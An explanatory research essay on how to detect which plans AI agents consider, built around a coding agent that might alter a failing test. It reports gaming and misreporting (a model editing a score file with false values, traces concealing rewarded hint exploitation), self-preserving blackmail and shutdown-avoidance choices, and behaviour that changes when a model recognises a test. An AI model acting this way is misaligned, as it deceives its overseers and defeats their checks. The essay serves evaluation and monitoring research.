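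The aligned models did better in simpler cases, by about 4 to 1 in single-round games and 2 to 1 in choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment shifts predictions towards how people ought to behave. This helps when people behave roughly that way but not when they bluff or retaliate. The 235 comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same decisions and related models, but the base models' advantage appeared across all 23 model families.

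So if a researcher asks an aligned agent what a programmer with an hour left would do about the failing test, the answer may describe what a good programmer should do. Asking is therefore a poor substitute for watching programmers. The study measured predictions about people, so it doesn't show whether aligned agents themselves alter fewer tests.

### Asking for options

Language models can produce good options on request. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 164 dilemmas, each with two options. For each dilemma, every model wrote a compromise and a "reframed" option that changed the conflict, for instance by bringing in someone whose interests nobody had mentioned. This produced 4,264 new options. Evaluators compared the new options from three of the models with options written by people and generally preferred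 the models', although there was a trade-off between how well an option was constructed and how practical it was.

These options show what the models can write when given a specification, but not what they would think of while acting. The definitions required every option to be realistic and ethically defensible, so a plan like altering the test would have failed the task. To learn whether models look beyond the two options on their own, a researcher could present the same dilemmas without asking for alternatives and count how often a model proposes one.

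The study also shows how much a menu can change a choice. When Choi and colleagues added the new options to the original two, 15 models chose one of the additions 82% of the time if GPT-5 had written them and 41% of the time if people had. Human participants chose one about 60% of the time in both cases. The two sets of additions belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the difference in the models' choices. Still, if a model writes the coding agent's menu of plans, it would be unwise to treat the agent's choices from that menu as typical of its behavior without one.

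A model's answers can also fail to match its behaviour. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a questionnaire to measure how much models favoured their own payoffs over other people's. It found no link, on average, between the answers and how the models played a social-dilemma game by default. The answers also changed with the type of prompt and showed signs of depending on the order of the options. A coding agent's list of acceptable repairs could be just as poor a guide to which repair it makes.

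### Forecasting plans too rare to see

Running the hotel task 10,000 times can miss a problem that occurs in other tasks. Suppose the agent alters the test half the time in one task out of every thousand and never in the rest. Its overall rate is 0.05%, but the hotel task is almost certainly one in which the agent never alters the test, in which case no number of runs would reveal the problem. Running 10,000 different tasks once each would produce about five altered tests.

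Jones and colleagues take advantage of this variation. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that an output sampled from it shows the behaviour in question. If task i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one altered test over n tasks is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 10,000 tasks at 0.01% each, that comes to 63%, although the agent is very unlikely to alter the test in any particular task.

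The researchers forecast the worst prompt in a large set from how the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a small one. They assume that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability toward zero by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 0.1% chance of producing an altered test, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The natural logarithms are −6.9 and −4.6, so the factor is two-thirds. The logarithm for the worst of 10,000 prompts should then be about −3.1, which is a chance of about 5%, and the worst of 100,000 should have a chance of about 13%. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest values.

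For dangerous instructions, the forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than that. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

The researchers also forecast misaligned choices. They generated 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in the harder cases, where no system prompt in the small set used for forecasting had made the misaligned answer more likely than the other.

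These results are useful, but a choice between two written answers is much easier to score than a program repair, and Jones and colleagues warn that the answers may not reflect open-ended behaviour. They also assume that the test prompts resemble those in real use. The method is also hard to apply to the coding agent because it needs elicitation probabilities above zero. Someone who samples 100 runs of each task will usually record zero for any task with a true rate well below 1%, and cannot extrapolate a trend from zeros alone.

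### A protocol for the coding agent

1. **Build the situation.** Write a specification that makes it clear that the test is right and the code is wrong. Make all four plans available, including a way to ask for help and a way to stop and report failure. Don't mention altering tests.
2. **Decide what counts as each plan before any runs.** Altering the test could include deleting it, skipping it or loosening it. Making the program return the expected number only for this test is a different trick and needs its own category. Classify actions by the changed files, and have two people check a sample.
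3. **Fix the settings.** Use the model version, temperature, tools, system prompt and amount of reasoning that the agent will have in real use, and report them all.
4. **Vary the task.** Write 1,000 versions with different bugs, programs and wordings, and run each one ten times from a clean start. That makes 10,000 runs.
5. **Record actions and traces separately.** Count the runs in which the agent altered the test and the runs in which its trace mentions doing so, even to reject it.
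6. **Score the plan if token probabilities are available.** Stop some runs just before the agent commits to a repair and score several wordings of each plan. Treat the total for each plan as a minimum.
7. **Ask for lists in new runs.** Start from the same point, but ask what the agent could do instead of letting it act. Never ask in a run whose action will count, because the question may suggest the plan.
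8. **Check that the method can detect an altered test.** In some extra versions, make the test wrong, so that altering it is the right repair. If the count is still zero there, look for a fault in the setup.
9. **Work out the limits.** Zero cases in 10,000 runs allow an average rate of about 0.03% on these versions. But there are only 1,000 versions, so by the same rule up to 0.3% of similar new tasks could be ones in which the agent regularly alters the test.
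10. **Look more closely at the worst versions.** Run the versions with the highest rates several hundred more times. Use these new runs to estimate their rates, because the first ten may have looked bad by chance. If at least ten versions have rates clearly above zero, try a forecast.

Suppose a plan to alter the test appears in 85% of the lists, 6% of the traces and 0.2% of the actions. The agent can produce the plan on request, sometimes writes it down while working and seldom carries it out. If the plan appeared in 85% of the lists but in no trace or action, we could learn little about the agent's behaviour from the lists, and the plan could still be present in its internal activity. The most worrying result would be for the plan to appear in 5% of the lists and 10% of the actions, because anyone relying on the lists would think the agent hardly ever considers a plan it carries out one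 time in ten.

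## Possibility questions and limited reasoning in language models

Researchers can also ask a model the possibility questions that psychologists asked people about Emily's cake. But the main finding in people came from making them answer within a second and a half, and a model has no obvious equivalent of that time limit.

### Taking a possibility judgment from a model

The simplest method is to ask "Is it possible for Emily to lie that the cake is nut-free?", request a yes or no, and count the answers over many runs. A rating from 1 to 7 can show finer differences. If the researcher can read token probabilities, the log-odds of "yes" against "no" are better still:

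L = ln[P(yes) / P(no)]

L is zero when the two answers are equally likely and positive when "yes" is more likely. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 99.9% for hailing a taxi and 99% for selling the car for a ride. A hundred runs would hardly distinguish the two actions, but their log-odds are 6.9 and 4.6.

Some models may lean towards "no" whatever the question is. To measure the lean, the researcher can also ask whether the action is impossible. Let s be how strongly the model favours treating the action as possible, and b its general lean towards "yes", which is negative if it leans towards "no". Then

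L("possible?") = s + b

L("impossible?") = −s + b

Half the difference between the two log-odds is s, and half their sum is b. If the log-odds for Emily's lie are −0.5 and −1.5, then s is 0.5 and b is −1. The model would answer "no" to both questions most of the time (62% and 82%), although it slightly favours treating the lie as possible. The calculation assumes that the model's lean towards "yes" or "no" is the same for both questions and that the model doesn't misread "impossible" as "possible". Hailing a taxi and teleporting to the airport are useful checks because the right answers are obvious.

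Researchers should also check the wording of their questions. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that rewordings that shifted people's moral ratings hardly moved the ratings of some models. So a model that gives the same answer to several versions of a question may be consistent, or it may be insensitive to a change in meaning. To tell which, researchers should include some rewordings that ought to change the answer. For the coding agent, "Can you change the test?" might be about whether the file is writable or whether the user would allow the change. Asking "Do you have the technical ability to edit this file?" removes most of the ambiguity.

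### Impossible, or just unlikely?

Researchers can also skip the question and compare the probabilities a model assigns to sentences that describe different events. This works poorly because a sentence's probability also depends on which words usually occur together. In an example from *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a traveler could fund scientific research and a microscope couldn't, but the word "microscope" fits the topic better.

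*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) finds that models' predictions don't reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. It describes an earlier test that used sentences about a woman filling an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water. Leaves are odd but possible, and water is impossible. On average, GPT-3 gave the odd but possible sentences a higher probability than the impossible ones, but two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, didn't do so consistently.

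Lepori and colleagues looked for the distinction inside the network instead. They used four categories. In their example of chilling a drink, using ice is probable, snow improbable, fire impossible and yesterday inconceivable. They fed a model pairs of sentences from different categories, recorded the network's activity at the final full stop, and subtracted one recording from the other. The average of these differences is a direction in the space of possible activity. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activity lay further along that direction.

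In models with at least two billion parameters, this method matched or beat sentence probability on three other sets of sentences, sometimes by a wide margin. The directions also helped to predict how many people would call an event possible. These examples use a model called Gemma-2-9B:

| Someone is about to… | People who said "possible" | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
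|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The comparison slightly favours the internal directions because it used three of them and only one measure of probability. However, predictions from three random directions were also worse than those from the internal directions, so the extra measurements can't fully explain the internal directions' advantage.

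These results show that a model can represent a distinction that its sentence probabilities obscure. Immorality wasn't one of the categories, so the results don't show whether the model treats immoral actions as less possible. A researcher could test this by comparing where Emily's lie and equally unlikely but harmless actions fall along the direction from improbable to impossible. However, that direction was also related to how likely, imaginable and sensible people found a sentence, so an immoral action might score as less possible only because the sentence about it is harder to picture.

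Poulsen and DeDeo's *Large language models in the labyrinth: Possibility spaces and moral constraints* (2023) seems closer to the moral question. Sivaprasad and colleagues credit it with showing that value influences a model when it considers possibilities. Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger, in *Human vs. LLM-Generated Possibilities Shape Moral Judgments*, cite it for the claim that models generate broader and qualitatively different sets of alternatives than people do. In their own study, people blamed someone more after considering a model's options than after coming up with options themselves. This is a good reason not to substitute a model's list for what people think of, but the study didn't test judgments of possibility.

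### Reasoning length as a measure of time

For models that write a reasoning trace before they answer, the number of tokens in the trace may be a substitute for response time. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda and colleagues (2025) found that problems that took people longer also produced longer traces. They tested DeepSeek-R1 on seven tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and intuitive reasoning. According to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), the correlations within tasks ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) report an average within-task correlation of 0.57 and a correlation between tasks of 0.97. The 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks because it is based on only seven pairs of averages.

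Question length can account for part of such a correlation, since people take longer to read a long question and models may write more about it. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of how people and models choose between explanations, question length had a correlation of 0.67 with people's response times. The researchers therefore removed the part of the response times and token counts that question length could predict, then correlated what was left. The relationship remained highly significant for at least one model, GPT-OSS-120B.

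The number of reasoning tokens a model uses doesn't track human response times on every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared models and people on 50 made-up words and found no general match, although the relationship was positive for one model, o4-mini. People can judge whether Emily could lie about a cake in a second or two, without written working, so this task may be more like judging a made-up word than solving a syllogism.

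Even a perfect correlation between tokens and seconds would not show how many tokens correspond to the 1,550 milliseconds that hurried participants had, because the correlation would be the same if a model wrote ten times as many tokens about every problem. The correlations also come from people and models that took as long as they needed, so they don't show that cutting a model's reasoning short has the same effect as hurrying a person.

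Hu and Wang describe a dispute about what the correlations mean. Dujmović compares people and models to birds and cars, arguing that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism. De Varda and colleagues reply that they claim only that people and models allocate effort similarly, not that they use similar algorithms. That seems a fair defence of their finding, but it makes the finding less useful here. The claim that immoral actions are excluded by default is about the process, and two systems could spend the most effort on the same questions through different processes.

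### Limiting the reasoning

To imitate the speeded condition, a researcher has to restrict a model's reasoning, not just measure it. Many models have a setting for this. *Exstill*, a paper about a computer chip, notes that the effort setting for OpenAI's reasoning models runs from "none" to "max" (Wei et al., 2026).

An effort setting doesn't necessarily change how much a model writes. Hu and Wang ran two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, on six reasoning tasks at low, medium and high effort. On arithmetic, the traces were about equally long at all three settings. The correlations with human response times also hardly changed. Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its effort and that the setting only caps it. But as they acknowledge, unchanged correlations are uninformative if the setting didn't alter the traces, and it mostly didn't. Their statistical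 tests of the effect of effort were also inconclusive. Their better evidence is that harder arithmetic problems produced longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons, which is hard to explain if the models just write a standard amount.

The effort setting has a much larger effect in some other models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimates that GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run at low effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium. More reasoning also made the strongest models less sensitive to nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented. The amount of reasoning can also depend on the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much when one of the options was preselected. A model might also write more about immoral actions than about ordinary ones at the same effort setting, so researchers have to report how many tokens the model used for each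 kind of action.

A hard cap on reasoning length gives more control. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes a cap for open models in which the researchers insert the end-of-reasoning marker once the trace reaches a set length, and the model then has to answer. On tests about what characters in a story know and believe, capped models often did better than models without a cap. On one test, the best cap was 1,000 tokens for a smaller Qwen model and 2,000 for a larger one. On another, the larger model did best with 1,000. A cap can therefore remove unhelpful reasoning, whereas the deadline in the speeded experiments is assumed to remove useful reflection.

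A cap can also produce what looks like default exclusion, depending on where it stops the reasoning. Suppose a model reasoning about Emily first writes that a lie would endanger a child and that she shouldn't tell it, and then writes that the question is whether she could. The model would probably answer "no" if capped after the first point and "yes" if capped after the second. It may have had no tendency to treat the lie as impossible before it started writing. The answer would depend on the order of its points, and many models learn to mention risks early.

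Asking the model to reason briefly avoids cutting it off suddenly, but how it reasons briefly then depends on its training. A person in a hurry does less of her usual reasoning, whereas a model may have learned a separate style for short answers, with a different level of caution. Hu and Wang cite earlier research in which smaller models learned to copy a reasoning model's traces. The smaller models still wrote long traces, but their average correlation with human effort fell from 0.64 to 0.34. So the length of a trace partly reflects how the model learned to write traces, not just how hard the problem is.

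### Answering with no written reasoning

The strictest limit on reasoning is to have the model answer immediately. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token when the preceding text is the same length. It therefore does about as much computation to answer "yes" about hailing a taxi as about lying to a class of children, so timing the answer would reveal almost nothing.

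The difference in probability between the two answers is more informative. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found that models' confidence was related to human response times, even after controlling for whether the answer was correct and whether the content matched people's expectations. On logic problems, models were more confident when people answered faster. In the drift-diffusion model, a small difference between "yes" and "no" would correspond to weak evidence, which makes people slow. But this difference measures difficulty, and doesn't show what the model would have answered with less time.

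The sequence of layers is the nearest thing to time within a single token. Lepori and colleagues found that activity in early layers already separated inconceivable events from the rest, while the distinction between improbable and impossible events emerged last. A researcher could check whether immoral actions are represented close to impossible ones in early layers and further from them in later layers. This would test default exclusion more directly than capping the reasoning does, although a model never has to act on its early-layer activity.

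### Crossing the kind of action with the reasoning budget

A fuller experiment would use the same five kinds of action as the human studies. The stories should be new, since models may have read the published ones during training. The actions should be similar in length, and the immoral and irrational ones should be equally unlikely. Each action would appear with both questions ("possible?" and "impossible?") at several reasoning budgets, such as no reasoning, 50 tokens, 500 tokens and no limit. The researcher would sample many traces at each budget and count outright refusals separately from "no".

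Suppose a model is asked whether an immoral action is possible, and it answers "yes" 60% of the time with no reasoning and 90% of the time with unlimited reasoning. This resembles the human result, but at least three explanations would fit. Default exclusion means the model treats the action as less possible until it has reasoned. Trained refusal means the model has learned to answer "no" to anything bad, and reasoning weakens this tendency. A bias towards "no" means the model answers "no" more often to every question when it can't reason. The table shows the share of "yes" answers expected under each explanation, from no reasoning to unlimited reasoning.

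| Explanation | Ordinary action, "possible?" | Immoral action, "possible?" | Immoral action, "impossible?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default exclusion | 98% → 98% | 60% → 90% | 40% → 10% |
| Trained refusal | 98% → 98% | 60% → 90% | 2% → 10% |
| Bias towards "no" | 89% → 98% | 60% → 90% | 2% → 10% |

The figures are hypothetical and follow from the equations for s and b. Default exclusion lowers s for immoral actions, so answers to the two questions move in opposite directions. Trained refusal and a bias towards "no" each reduce "yes" answers to both questions, but only the bias affects answers about ordinary actions.

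The bottom row also shows why log-odds are better than percentages here. The same bias lowers the results for immoral and ordinary actions equally in log-odds, by 1.8. In percentages, it lowers immoral actions by 30 points and ordinary ones by only 9, because ordinary actions start so close to 100%. Someone comparing the percentages might wrongly conclude that morality made the difference.

The reversed question might miss a model that has learned to discourage bad actions by any means, since such a model could answer "yes" when asked whether the lie is impossible. Irrational actions, such as selling the car for a ride, can help distinguish this kind of trained refusal from a default like people's. Hurried people also called irrational actions impossible more often, so a model with the same default should too. A model trained to avoid harm has little reason to deny that someone could sell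 the car for a ride. The researcher could also give the no-reasoning questions to a base model and its aligned version. An effect that appears only in the aligned version probably comes from the later training, whereas a default learned from human writing should appear in both.

More reasoning might instead make the model less likely to call immoral actions possible, perhaps because a longer trace gives it more chances to mention a rule against them. That would count against default exclusion, which predicts the opposite.

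None of these experiments separates the three explanations. Lepori and colleagues tested plausibility without a category of immoral actions, and the studies that varied the reasoning budget tested other things, such as arithmetic. Poulsen and DeDeo's work dates from 2023, before models had adjustable reasoning budgets. For now, a quick "no" from a model about an immoral action is weak evidence that the model treats the action as impossible, and weaker evidence still that a coding agent wouldn't think of altering a test.

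## Checking a model's stated options against its reasoning and internal activity

Suppose the coding agent has fixed the booking program without changing the failing test. To find out whether it considered changing the test, a researcher can ask it afterwards, read the reasoning trace it wrote while working, or examine its internal activity. The closest human methods are, respectively, retrospective reports, thinking aloud, and tests that need no report, such as lexical decision.

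### Asking the agent afterwards

A driver who lists her options after choosing a taxi has to remember them, but the agent usually still has the conversation in its input, so it can produce a list by rereading its work or by guessing what a programmer would have considered. A researcher can check for this by showing the same transcript to a second model and asking which repairs the agent considered. If the second model identifies them just as well, the agent's account adds nothing to what an outside reader could work out.

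Researchers can also plant a thought in a model and check whether the model reports it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this concept injection. To get a pattern that represents "bread", the experimenter records the model's activity just before it answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts its average activity for other words. The experimenter then tells the model that researchers can inject thoughts, adds the pattern to its activity, and asks whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. In control runs, the experimenter adds no pattern.

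At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. It reported an injected thought in none of 100 control runs. An injection sets *c* in the measurement equation to 1 and a control run sets it to 0, so the hit rate estimates *r* and the false-alarm rate estimates *f*. By the rule of three, *f* could still be as high as 3%.

If the coding agent had the same hit rate, *f* were zero, and 3% of its later accounts mentioned altering the test, it would have considered that plan in about 15% of runs. If *f* were 3%, it might never have considered the plan. The real rates could be quite different, since altering a failing test fits the agent's task, whereas "bread" was unrelated to the conversation. Lindsey had also told Opus 4.1 what to look for. When the prompt asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses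 suggested that it had noticed the injection.

Other researchers have tried concept injection on models that anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports results for Gemma3-27B before and after it was trained to be an assistant.

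| Model | Reported an injection when there was one | Reported one when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 4% to 54%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 runs |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% to 32%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 runs |
| Gemma3-27B, assistant | 11% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, base | 40% to 42% | 42% |

The base model has a high hit rate but no ability to detect injections, because it reports them just as often when there are none. Psychologists deal with this problem by calculating

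d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A model with 60% hits and 20% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.1. A model with 90% hits and 60% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.0, so it is no better at telling the two kinds of run apart and just answers "yes" more often.

An injection can also make a model answer "yes" to other odd questions. At one setting, Qwen reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, although it reported injected thoughts more often.

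The models in Lederman and Mahowald's study were much worse at naming the concept than at noticing the injection. Depending on the layer, Qwen named it correctly in 1% to 14% of trials and Llama in 1% to 13%. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 3,542 were "apple". The researchers conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but can't reliably tell what it is. This would be a serious problem for a list of options, because an agent might correctly report that it had considered another repair but name a typical one, such as asking for help, when the plan had actually been to alter the test.

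Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models detect injections specifically. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two, so the models may have been responding to anything unusual. Similarly, the coding agent might report thoughts about altering a test file because the file looks strange, whether or not it considered altering it while working.

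*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found that eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters couldn't report when a run had been altered. Across 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the models' reports ranked the altered run higher 50.07% of the time, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. Yet a simple classifier reading the network's activity detected the alterations with 96% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. After training to report such alterations, one model correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered runs in a new test. The information was therefore present in the untrained models' activity but missing from their reports. These models were much smaller than Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, so the findings don't contradict the results from those two models. But a report from a model like these that it hadn't considered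 an option would be almost worthless as evidence.

Models can also give false accounts of their intentions, as people do. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2005), recounted in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the faces afterwards. Many people didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Lindsey ran a similar test on Opus 4.1 by inserting "bread" as its reply where the word made no sense. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the activity pattern for "bread" into the model before the reply, it accepted the word as intentional. Its account depended on its earlier activity and not just on the text, but the account was false because Lindsey had chosen the word.

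A researcher could instead ask the agent whether it tends to alter tests. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the evidence on such self-knowledge is mixed. Binder and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that a model's judgments about grammar matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments matched them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that models trained to follow certain preferences learned to act on them long before they could report them accurately. A coding agent could therefore habitually alter tests without being able to report it.

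### Reading the trace

People who think aloud mostly describe thoughts they would have had anyway, but an agent's reasoning trace affects what the agent writes next. The trace is therefore part of the reasoning as well as a record of it. A plan that appears in the trace counts as considered in the written reasoning, but it is harder to know what the trace leaves out.

Researchers usually test this with hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours answer C. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced by the hint and checked its reasoning trace for an acknowledgement of the hint. The design follows Chen and colleagues (2025). Young reports that they found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of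 the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

In Young's study, the hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 runs, and the models acknowledged the hint in their traces in about 70% of these. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% between models and also varied by hint. Models acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own previous answer.

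These percentages depend heavily on the procedure. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, nearly double the earlier one, perhaps because the hints were more explicit. A second way of classifying the same traces raised the overall figure from 70% to 83%. Some switches may also have been unrelated to the hint's content. If adding any sentence changed 6% of answers, a third of those changes would match the hinted option by chance. These chance matches would make up about 7% of the switches Young counted, and the model would have no influence from the hint's content to acknowledge in those traces.

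*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder at C and find a real argument for it. A trace that gives this argument describes how the model reached C but not why it looked harder at C. This is less of a problem when studying option generation, where the question is mainly whether a plan appears in the trace at all.

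The hint test, however, measures omitted influences rather than omitted options. To adapt it, a researcher could take the runs in which the coding agent altered the test and count how many traces mention the plan before the edit. Some of Nelle and Cushman's participants failed the same kind of check by leaving out the word they had chosen. If 30% of traces omitted a plan that the agent carried out, researchers would have little reason to rely on traces to identify the plans it rejected.

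Traces could also omit bad plans at a different rate. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 95% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Traces might therefore be especially good at showing bad plans, though perhaps not when training has rewarded those plans. Chen and colleagues found that models rewarded in training for exploiting hints disclosed this in their traces less than 2% of the time. An agent rewarded in training for passing tests by any means could be similarly unlikely to disclose a bad plan.

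A researcher can check whether a sentence in the trace affects the outcome by deleting it and letting the agent continue from that point many times. If deleting "but the test is right" raises the rate of altered tests from 0.2% to 5%, the sentence was helping to prevent them. Lanham and colleagues edited Claude models' traces in similar ways, and Young reports that how much this changed the answers varied substantially between tasks. Newer models can be harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

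### Reading words before the model writes them

A lexical decision test gives only indirect evidence that an idea is active in someone's mind, and the experimenter can't remove the idea to see what changes. In a network, researchers can try to read the idea directly and to remove it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans poetry, according to the article *J-Space* (2026). In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) have since developed the Jacobian lens, a method for reading candidate words.

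A language model processes text in layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. The method has three steps:

1. Calculate how a small change in those numbers would affect the model's chance of writing each word, either next or later on.
2. Average the results over 1,000 texts, which leaves the effects that hold in general.
3. Use the averages to score every word in the vocabulary for a new state. The words at the top of the ranking are those the model is disposed to write, even if it never does.

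When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was completing a rhyme that began "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. The model then wrote a line ending in "the coming fight". To test whether the decoded plan influenced the output, the researchers replaced the pattern for "fight" with the pattern for "light". The line then ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the planned ending was affecting earlier words too.

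Similar swaps changed the answers to factual questions with an unstated intermediate step. The model answered "eight" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but "six" when the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in its internal activity. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

A word can also appear in the ranking without affecting how the model does the task. When the model read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared about equally often whatever the task was. When the task was to name a famous author in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap.

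The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model broke lines of text at about the right width, no numbers appeared in the ranking, though they did appear when it had to state the width. The basic form of the lens also covers only single tokens, so it might show "cheat" or "fake" for the coding agent, but not "change the expected number of nights".

Some words appear merely by association. As the model read a long list of animals, the ranking soon included nearly every animal on the list, even those the model hadn't reached yet. A failing test might similarly bring up many words about cheating. Gurnee and colleagues also found that a concept appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it than when it wasn't mentioned. An instruction to leave the tests alone could therefore produce the signal a researcher is looking for.

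The case closest to the coding agent comes from an evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file containing the score. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the ranking. This suggests that the network represented its action as manipulation, but not that it had weighed any other plan first. A single selected case also can't show how often the word appears during honest work.

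### Trained answers and recognised tests

People may leave the hijacking off a list to look good, while a model can leave something out because training has taught it a standard answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested the suspicion that assistants learn to deny having thoughts by removing the pattern associated with refusals from Gemma3-27B's activity. The share of real injections the model reported rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Many of the missing reports therefore seem to have been due to how the model had learned to answer, rather than a failure to detect the injection.

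Lederman and Mahowald found a similar sign in trials where models denied an injection. Activity in the middle layers favoured "yes" over "no" much more strongly than in control runs, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, but the later layers suppressed it. This resembles a low *d*, the chance that a person is willing to disclose an option she remembers. An anonymous list may make a driver franker, but promising a model privacy doesn't remove what it has learned.

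The difference Young found between traces and final answers looks more like the difference between what a person reports privately and publicly. When a hint had changed the answer, 87.5% of traces mentioned it, by a rough keyword count, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress mention of the hint. However, the questions asked for exactly one answer, so a model that replies with little more than a letter has no reason to discuss the hint. Asking afterwards what had influenced the answer would be a fairer test.

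Recognising a test can affect what a model does as well as what it reports. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to try to avoid being shut down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the ranking. In 180 runs, the model never attempted blackmail, and its reasoning stated that the scenario was a test 71% of the time. When the researchers removed the patterns for 28 words and word fragments connected with tests and fiction, the model stated that the scenario was a test only 3% of the time and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

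Recognising the test probably helped to prevent the blackmail, but it wasn't the only reason, since the model usually still declined on ethical grounds. Removing 28 patterns might also disturb its reasoning in other ways. Removing 28 unrelated patterns for comparison would help to rule this out.

Social desirability changes the driver's list of options only after she has chosen the taxi. But an agent that recognises a test might behave well, write a harmless trace and give a harmless account, all because it recognised the test. Agreement among the three therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent would do the same in ordinary use. Test recognition is also hard to measure in a coding agent because the 28 patterns included "testing", "mock", "dummy" and "benchmark", which programmers use for ordinary software tests.

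### When the three kinds of evidence disagree

The table shows 1,000 hypothetical runs in which the coding agent fixed the code. For each run, the researcher records whether the later account mentions altering the test, whether the trace does, and whether a detector finds that plan in the network's activity.

| Account | Trace | Activity | Runs | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 20 | The agent considered the plan and rejected it |
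| No | Yes | Yes | 30 | The agent considered the plan, but its account left it out |
| No | Yes | No | 10 | The agent considered the plan in writing, and the detector probably missed it |
| Yes | No | Yes | 10 | The agent may have considered the plan without writing it down |
| No | No | Yes | 90 | The network represented something related to the plan, perhaps only an association |
| Yes | No | No | 9 | The researcher's question probably suggested the plan |
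| No | No | No | 831 | There is no sign of the plan, but all three methods could have missed it |

The plan appears in the traces of 60 runs, and in the accounts of 20 of those. It also appears in the accounts of 19 of the other 940 runs. If the traces were a perfect standard, *r* for the accounts would be 33% and *f* would be 2%. The researcher should also delete the trace from the conversation and ask for the accounts again. If *r* then falls from 33% to 2%, the agent had only been repeating what it read in the trace.

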